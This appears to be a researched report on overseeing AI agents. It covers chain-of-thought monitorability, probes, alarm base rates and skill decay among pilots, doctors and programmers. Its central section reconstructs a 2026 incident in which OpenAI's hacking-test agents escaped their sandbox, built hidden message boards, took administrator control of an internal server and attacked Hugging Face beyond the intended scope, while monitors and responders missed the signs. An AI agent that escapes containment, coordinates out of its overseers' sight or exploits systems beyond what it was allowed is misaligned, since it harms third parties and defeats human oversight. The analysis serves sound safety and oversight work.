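OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied what makes a chain of thought easier or harder to monitor by measuring how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text after the first stage of training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to a model's structure also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and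 training on text written by other models could increase control. Although Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour, they conclude that the chain of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

If so, developers will find the loss hard to avoid, because it comes partly from the same improvements that make models useful. A plan to cheat in a chain of thought is still strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of such a plan, which never proved good behaviour, is now weaker evidence of it than it was a year ago.

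Overseers could at least track the decline in chain-of-thought monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers report an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on, including that the monitor catches the harm. The conditions form a chain, so when several indicators worsen together, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down. An overseer could then tell whether the monitor is weak or the reasoning text no longer contains much to find.

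### Internal activations

If the text becomes less informative, overseers might look inside the model instead. Besides the natural language autoencoders described earlier, researchers use probes, which are small statistical tests trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, such as one that tends to come before a risky action.

The forum post *Rogue AI agents* describes probes that predicted an agent's use of tools and the associated risks with promising accuracy, though they separated some types of risk poorly. The features linked to these predictions included signals about password changes and access permissions. The post cautions that the probes may partly be picking up words already in the agent's prompt. If the prompt mentions passwords, a simple text search would find that too.

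A probe is also trained on examples, so it is best at detecting what its makers anticipated. Few overseers could use one, because a company that rents a model from its developer usually can't access the model's activations.

### Reports from outsiders

A failure that is new to the operators on duty is sometimes already known to people outside the plant. In September 1977, eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also misread a rising water level and interfered with the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo warning how dangerous this would have been at full power, and an engineer at another power company separately analysed the misleading combination of rising level and falling pressure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that nobody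 passed the correct response on to the plants, so the event was still new to the crew on duty in 1979.

AI companies receive outside reports from customers, security researchers and evaluators. These people don't share the company's assumptions, but they usually see less of the system, and the company has some control over what they see.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based that claim partly on the company's monitoring of how staff use the models, which combined checks that block actions with later automated reviews of records. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.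 They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public report alone therefore gave too favourable a picture. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not inspect the monitoring, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After Anthropic announced broader access for some evaluators in October, METR expected different terms for later work.

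### Why most alerts are false

No one can read every transcript, so overseers depend on alarms. Even an accurate alarm produces mostly false alerts if the failure it is meant to detect is rare.

Suppose that one agent run in 10,000 is bad. An alarm catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, the results would on average be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
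|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that an alert is true is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0089

or about one in 112. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, an overseer will spend almost 19 hours on false alerts for every bad run found. The overseer will also learn, correctly, that almost every alert is harmless. Someone in that position can easily dismiss the true one, much as the crew at Three Mile Island dismissed the hot pipe.

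A stricter alarm would raise fewer false alerts, but it would usually catch fewer bad runs too. If it flagged only 0.1% of harmless runs and still caught 90% of the bad ones, about one alert in 12 would be true. If it caught only 60% of the bad ones, one alert in 18 would be true, and 40 of the 100 bad runs would go unnoticed. Partnership on AI warns that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures. It adds that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

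### Why alarms may stay silent on new failures

In practice, developers estimate a figure like the 90% in this example by testing an alarm on cases of misbehaviour they already have. AISI revised one of its cheating monitors several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on cases that staff had identified by hand. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss other cases. A test like this can't measure how well a monitor finds kinds of cheating that nobody has yet noticed.

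Suppose that ten of the 100 bad runs in the example involve a new kind of failure that the alarm can't distinguish from harmless work. The alarm has only a 1% chance of flagging each one, so there is about a 90% chance that it flags none of them. The total number of alerts falls by about nine in 10,000, which nobody would notice. The developer can still truthfully report that the alarm catches 90% of known failures.

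Reducing false alarms can make new failures harder to catch. When developers adjust an alarm to stop flagging something odd but harmless, they may also stop it from flagging the first instance of a new failure that looks similar. An alarm that flags anything unusual has a better chance of catching new failures, but most unusual runs are harmless. If such an alarm caught 90% of bad runs and flagged 5% of harmless ones, only about one alert in 560 would be correct.

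Companies can run a second check on the alerts from the first. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would reduce the 10,089 alerts to about 181, of which 81 would be true. An overseer could reasonably read them all. But the second check only examines what the first one flagged, so it can't catch a new failure that the first classified as ordinary work.

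## What did overseers do when OpenAI's agents failed in an unforeseen way in 2026?

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of trouble at least three times before their agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents carried on after the first two. After the third, staff repaired the damage and restarted the tests two days later. The fullest account of who saw what is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, so most of the evidence comes from the company whose decisions are in question.

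Most of the trouble came from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, and ran the test in sandboxes with no direct internet access. It switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models at their most capable. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, an internal storage service that could reach the internet. Agents could write files to Artifactory as well as read them.

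### Late May: the first sighting

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found this and began adding notes of their own. By 26 May, some had used Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow.

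OpenAI has not identified the team or said how the team interpreted what it saw. A request for a missing file looks fairly innocent, so the team may have taken it for a quirk or a broken task.

OpenAI's team saw in late May that agents were reaching the internet, but the technical report does not specify which kind of access the team saw. Some agents were exploiting a flaw, while others were getting online through a second service that OpenAI deliberately provided for some experiments. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* therefore went slightly beyond the evidence when it concluded that OpenAI knew at the time that its models were exploiting the flaw.

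The sighting came at a useful time, about two weeks before OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" model on 11 June. This was apparently the model that later led the attack, and it had access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier models had left there. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled this chronology from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

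### 27 June: an alert traced to a hacking test

On the evening of 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

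The technical report gives no reason for this advice. The most likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test for agents, so a port sweep would have looked like part of it. Responders may have felt they had explained the alert once they traced it to the test.

That frame accounts for the port sweep much better than for the message board the responders had found, which was the one cue that did not fit. A test of individual hacking skill gives agents no reason to contact each other, and OpenAI had designed the sandboxes to keep them apart.

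The 27 June investigation identified who was causing the alert but did not establish how much control the agents had. The agents had already created two administrator accounts on Artifactory, but responders found evidence of an unauthorised account only in July.

As far as the published record shows, the responders were under little of the pressure that the United 232 crew faced. Stopping the evaluation would probably have wasted computing time and delayed a result. They could have paused the run and kept investigating.

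### 4 to 7 July: an outage becomes a security incident

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the outage found the unauthorised account, unapproved storage areas, and add-on scripts that could run commands. They concluded that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service.

The responders then did competent security work. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its contents as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They also blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after the responders opened the incident, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

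This time the responders treated the incident as a compromised server, which matched most of what they could see. Security teams have well-practised procedures for that, but these mainly cover finding out how an intruder got in and checking that the hole is closed. Someone who knew that separate agents had been teaching each other ways out would also have asked what the agents would do with the next service they shared. The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, and OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post on the incident that the rebuild wiped it only as a side effect.

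The repair seemed to work at first. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website. By that afternoon, agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names.

OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the first message board was in use. The company believes this training rewarded some agents for finding unofficial ways to collaborate, which probably made the agents think of doing so more readily during the tests. If so, part of the cause was in the model, and repairing the server could not have removed that part.

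### Hugging Face detects an intruder

The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face used language models to sort its security signals, and several of its tools had picked up the intrusion. But the security training organisation SANS notes that the agents' first probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

Accounts differ on what went wrong next. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes a later Hugging Face report, says that the security tools produced signals but nothing combined them during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system did connect the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. In both accounts, Hugging Face's computers held evidence of the attack before anyone was in a position to act on it. The security team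 cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July.

The staff then had to work out what the intruder had done. During the response, they had recovered the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had taken over. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions.

Nobody could read all the logs quickly, so the staff gave them to leading commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and that the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's.

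Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. This improvisation also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. But Hugging Face hosts such models as its business, and few other victims would have had the hardware and skill to start running one during an emergency.

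The logs were long and hard to analyze. The agents had disguised their data, and noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. SANS adds that the responders had to sift through the agents' monologues and through test code that looked like malware.

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had correctly worked out that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, and had noticed that the system seemed to be built on a security research tool. But it described the unknown model as either a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an unrestricted downloadable one, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not list the possibility that a company's own test had escaped from its sandbox.

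This gap in the diagnosis probably did little harm, because Hugging Face had to close the security holes, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials no matter who the attacker was.

### 17 to 21 July: two investigations meet

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. But twelve days earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in its own hacking test had taken over a server, and Hugging Face was now describing an attack by a swarm of agents.

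The connection is easier to see now than it was then, when there were other plausible suspects. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Sysdig had documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack earlier that month. The staff who wrote to Hugging Face may also have had no part in the Artifactory repair. Even so, checking whether OpenAI's own tests had been in contact with Hugging Face would have taken little effort.

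The alert that finally exposed the agents came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own network. Agents running on a different internal model had found a stolen signing key, and the means to use it, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the system could read. Earlier agents had left the key there. The new agents used it to make themselves administrators again. Times below are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
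|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of one of the underlying machines |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the hacking challenge that the test had set |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
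| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the new administrator account |

The responders stopped the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The agents greatly extended their access in that time, though it would be a reasonable amount of time to investigate many security alerts. After stopping the runs, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

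At that point, OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The responders had found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files since 9 July. The files included credentials for Hugging Face, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems.

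The matching credentials suggested that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, but didn't prove it, because more than one intruder can find the same leaked credentials. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the same storage account and the hostname (a computer's network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. An unrelated attacker would have had no obvious reason to involve a server inside OpenAI.

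Each company had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face had the hostname but had not named a culprit, while OpenAI had the stolen credentials but had been treating the two events as unrelated. Willison highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for the credentials to be cancelled. Nobody seems to have been checking whether OpenAI was the attacker.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but staff later found one more version in light use and shut it down on 29 July. The diagnosis was also incomplete, because in July both companies still thought the agents had mainly been looking for the test answers rather than information about the scorer.

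### Where did the response break down?

OpenAI had enough warning signs in May and June, but it was much worse at detecting problems in July. The agents had used the second message board for almost eleven days when an attack on OpenAI's network, separate from the one on Hugging Face, set off the alert of 19 July. OpenAI used AI monitors to read chains of thought elsewhere in the company but did not run them on these evaluations. The agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope".

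Overseers failed to diagnose the problem more than once, for different reasons. On 27 June, the responders had the important evidence but apparently did not see what it implied. On 5 July, the people in charge had a good explanation for the evidence they had seen, but they lacked the evidence that would have contradicted it.

The 5 July error was partly a failure of communication. A team had seen the message board in May, and on-call responders had seen it again on 27 June. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not know it existed or did not understand its significance. The information therefore seems to have been lost within OpenAI's incident response as well as between teams.

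It is harder to show that staff lacked the authority to act. They took Artifactory offline on 5 July and stopped the evaluations on 19 July, so someone had that authority once the problem counted as a security compromise. On 27 June the on-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI does not explain who would have made the decision if they had advised stopping. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can halt a run, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt.

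Stopping the run on 27 June might have achieved little by itself. OpenAI took the whole service offline on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet three days later. To contain this failure for long, the responders had to understand that the agents were sharing discoveries and would look for another place to do it. The missed diagnosis seems to have mattered most, and poor communication made it much harder to correct.

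### How much of this is hindsight?

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning of an event, to think it was more predictable than it was. Anyone reading the timeline knows which alerts led to the attack on Hugging Face, but the responders saw those alerts among others, and OpenAI has not published how many others.

That missing number matters for judging the 27 June decision to let the run continue. The decision looks much more ordinary if hacking tests set off port-sweep alerts every week and all the earlier ones were harmless, but careless if such alerts were rare. The late-May sighting raises the same problem, since people who train AI models presumably see a lot of strange behaviour that turns out to be harmless.

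It is fairer to judge the staff by whether they had reason to act on what they knew at the time. They could recognise that agents were breaking the conditions of the test without foreseeing an attack on another company. If supposedly separate agents are exchanging information, the test no longer measures what each can do alone. That was a good reason to pause the run even if the agents were harmless.

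It is harder to blame anyone for failing to predict the second message board, made of folder names, or for not suspecting OpenAI when Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Few people would have thought of either possibility in early July.

OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post uses "should" instead of "could". With "should", OpenAI comes close to admitting a mistake, whereas "could" means only that an earlier response was possible.

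Hindsight can also make a proposed remedy look more effective than it would have been. OpenAI states that the monitoring it now runs on chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, because the agents wrote plainly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after the investigation, during which it had used its findings to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The people who received an earlier alert would also still have had to decide what it meant, and on 27 June people in that position let the run continue.

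### Can OpenAI's account be trusted?

OpenAI had reasons to present itself well. Its technical report describes outside lawyers as key partners in the response. Schneier asked publicly why the company was not facing charges under American computer crime law. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the July disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also pointed out that a violation depends on whether someone knowingly hacks a website. OpenAI therefore had an interest in how it described what its staff knew.

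The first public statement was selective. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but did not mention the late-May sighting, the decision of 27 June or the repair in early July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends the changes in the public accounts of the incident by arguing that the evidence changed. This is a good defence for details of the attack that took weeks to reconstruct, but a weaker one for the 27 June decision, which OpenAI's on-call staff had made more than three weeks before the statement. Whoever wrote the statement may not have known about that decision, however.

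ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them.

The August report contained much more detail, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that it included essentially none of the agents' verbatim reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. The lack of employees' reasoning is the more serious omission for understanding the overseers. Investigators of Three Mile Island could ask the operators why they had misread their instruments, but OpenAI's report quotes no responder, so outsiders can only guess how the people behind the 27 June decision understood the situation.

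Mowshowitz sometimes claims more than the record supports. He writes that an OpenAI team saw the message board several times and decided not to interfere, halt the work or report it to their superiors. The 27 June advice fits that description fairly well, but for late May, OpenAI has disclosed only that a team observed the activity. The team may have reported it to somebody who did nothing, or may never have considered whether to intervene.

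Outside investigators did not fill this gap. Their report covered the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which began on 26 June and so excluded the May sighting. The investigators also could not confirm the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before publication. METR, which employed two of the three investigators, has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

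The dates and events in the timeline are still probably reliable. OpenAI volunteered the late-May sighting and the 27 June decision, both of which embarrassed it and would have been hard for an outsider to discover. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the key findings. Hugging Face also reconstructed the attack from its own records, and noze found nothing in it that contradicted OpenAI's explanation. The reasons behind the decisions remain largely unknown.

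### Comparable incidents

In both the UK AI Security Institute's accidental experiment with an unsolvable task and the attack on Hugging Face, agents kept looking for ways to cheat after honest attempts had failed, and used outside internet services to do it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A list of unsolved tasks would have helped the responders identify which agents were most likely to look for another way to succeed.

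OpenAI has described a separate incident at Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking abilities. Irregular meant to keep its tests off the internet, but a configuration error let the models reach it. OpenAI's sandbox failed in a more unusual way, through flaws in Artifactory that nobody had known about. In both cases the overseers also mistakenly believed the environment was sealed, which would have made the early signs of an escape easier to misread.

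At both OpenAI and the UK institute, the first firm warning came from ordinary computer security tools. Such tools can show that a program is scanning a network or using a strange credential, but not that the program is an agent stuck on an impossible task or that it got the idea from another agent. In both cases, explaining the behaviour took knowledge of the task. OpenAI's responders needed that knowledge from the people who trained the models and ran the tests, and in early July they did not have it.

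OpenAI had previously released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite testers' unease. The responders on 27 June had a much more specific warning, but it did not stop the run either.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Sandbox escapes are therefore no longer new to the field, although an overseer may still be seeing one for the first time. The Decoder's report doesn't give the total number of agent runs, so the figure doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

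## Does working alongside automation wear away the skill to step in?

The quick repair of OpenAI's compromised server probably drew on the responders' years of ordinary security work. As AI agents take over more of that work, future responders may have less experience of it. This worry long predates AI agents, and researchers usually trace it to a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

### Bainbridge's argument

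Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. She argues that designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator changes a setting with few actions, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct, which makes it hard to tell whether odd readings come from a fault or from the corrections. People usually take over because something is already wrong, so the task requires more skill than usual from someone whose skills have declined.

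Automation also weakens operators' ability to diagnose problems. To invent a strategy for an unusual situation, an operator has to know how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people acquire this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and recall it efficiently only if they use it often, so classroom teaching alone does little. Some of her contemporaries feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

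An operator who steps in also has to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that.

Watching is hard too, because even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Asking operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

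Training might help operators keep the skill to step in, but trainers can't simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge thought they should teach general strategies and simulate rare events that the trainees don't know about. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence". She also thought operators of the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they get the least practice at work.

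Bainbridge acknowledged that her argument doesn't apply when stopping a process is simple and cheap, because the automatic system can then shut it down and nobody has to take over in a hurry. This exception covers many AI agents, but not one that is halfway through changing a live database. She also reasoned largely from other people's studies, and her claim about later generations of operators was a prediction.

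### Four ways of being unready

Bainbridge's argument brings together several problems that call for different evidence.

| Problem | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | The person could once do the task unaided but has lost the ability through lack of practice | Unaided tests of the same people before and after a long period with automation, compared with people who kept practising |
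| Skill never acquired | The person learned the job when automation was already doing this part of it | Unaided tests of beginners whom researchers had randomly assigned to learn with or without the automation |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | The person has the skill but has not been following events closely | Slower or worse takeover by people who were watching than by equally skilled people who were in control, with a gap that shrinks once the watchers catch up |
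| Automation bias | The person has the skill and could check the evidence, but relies on the automated aid | More errors when the aid is wrong than the same people make with no aid |

Practice can restore a faded skill, but an overseer can't learn from it what an agent has been doing for the past three hours. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, similarly distinguish between reviewers who have lost competence, those who defer to an aid, and those who have not followed the situation. They cite earlier research in which automation bias also affected experts, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

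In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. People don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within a single session, so the testers had lost attention rather than skill.

### How fast do unused skills fade?

Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills fade faster on mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gives more precise rates, based on 1,344 results from 457 research reports. After people stopped practising, they lost half of their gains in accuracy within about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed within about 13 months.

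The 2025 analysis covered skills with a physical component, so its rates don't apply directly to someone reading transcripts. If Arthur and colleagues are right about mental tasks, the ability to diagnose a fault may fade sooner. But the rates come from people who stopped practicing completely, which few overseers do.

### What automation did to pilots

Airline pilots have worked alongside automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) switched off.

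Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. Without either aid, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses as they approached the airport. They missed seven of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots, compared with four when the autopilot was flying.

The pilots did worse when the researchers took away the computer that tracks the route and had them navigate by radio beacon. All but one could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. But four didn't set the final course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing. Three descended below the published minimum height, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot avoided all of these errors. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

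The researchers also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults.

| Share of the 16 pilots who | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| strayed from their altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

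Almost every pilot detected each fault, but they diagnosed the faults less reliably, and often too late to prevent the consequences. One fault was incorrect airspeed readings, which also began the Air France 447 accident. Fifteen pilots worked out that the readings were wrong, but fifteen came close to stalling, and half of them set off the stall warning at least four times.

Seven pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The result is a reason to doubt that drilling overseers on old failures will prepare them for new ones.

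About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were on something else 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, and 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the flight while the automation worked, and so had lost more skill. With only 16 pilots, the correlations are imprecise, and a pilot who is easily distracted might do badly with or without years of automation.

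The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had avoided automation, so it can't prove that their skills had declined. Decay is still the most likely explanation for the navigation errors, because all 16 pilots had trained extensively on radio beacons and none had kept practicing. Casner and colleagues also describe an older experiment, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), that did measure how pilots' skills changed. Pilots trained until they were proficient, stopped flying for four months and then retook the test. Their handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

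Strict enough tests show that hand-flying skill does fade. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

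The Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a test in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation (Gillen, 2010). The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence. Overseers' own judgement of whether they could still step in is therefore probably unreliable.

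### Taking over when automation fails

People can also be slow to take over when their skills are intact. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, to help with a navigation task, and then made it fail. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. People who had kept more control over the task lost less of that understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working through the information to passively receiving it. An experiment like this is too short for an old skill to decay, so it is good evidence that this "out-of-the-loop" problem is separate from skill loss.

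In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction that the more a system does for people, the worse they will cope when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall farther. Several of them had worked on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and compared the ranks with people's performance. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average correlation of 0.51) and worse performance when people had to take the task back (−0.34). The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. AI agents select actions, so they are in the riskier group.

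However, the individual experiments disagreed, and some found no harm. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, thought the evidence was especially weak for complicated work. They tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. In another paper, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so researchers should not expect to deduce from experimental data how people will perform in them.

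Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulator study was not a proper test of the effect because of problems with its simulation, measures and results. Experiments with realistic control rooms and qualified staff tend to be small, so a real effect can easily go unnoticed. But it is also plausible that trained operators can cope with a failure that someone who learned the task an hour earlier could not. If training protected the operators, the many people who supervise AI agents without any training would lack that protection.

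Neither side's experiments measured how skill changes over years. A person who recovers well from a failure in the first month with a new system could recover badly from one in the fifth year.

### The colonoscopy study

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement of professionals working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at several centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

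Gan and Gan, who summarise the study, caution that it was observational and can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, detection in the remaining examinations would have fallen even if the doctors were just as skilled as before. Doctors used to on-screen prompts might also have searched less carefully without them, a bad habit that could perhaps be corrected quickly. Automation bias in the strict sense can't explain the fall, because no aid was running in those examinations.

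A stronger study would randomly assign patients to AI or no AI and follow the same doctors for longer. It could also have some of the doctors return to working without AI for a few months. If their detection rate recovered within days, the drop was probably due to reduced effort, whereas a slow recovery would suggest that they were relearning a skill.

### Learning to program with AI

The best experiment on skills that people never acquire is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python add-on for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

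According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without scored 67%. The groups took about the same time, though four people without AI didn't finish the second task. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

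After watching the screen recordings, they sorted almost everyone in the AI group into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
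| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
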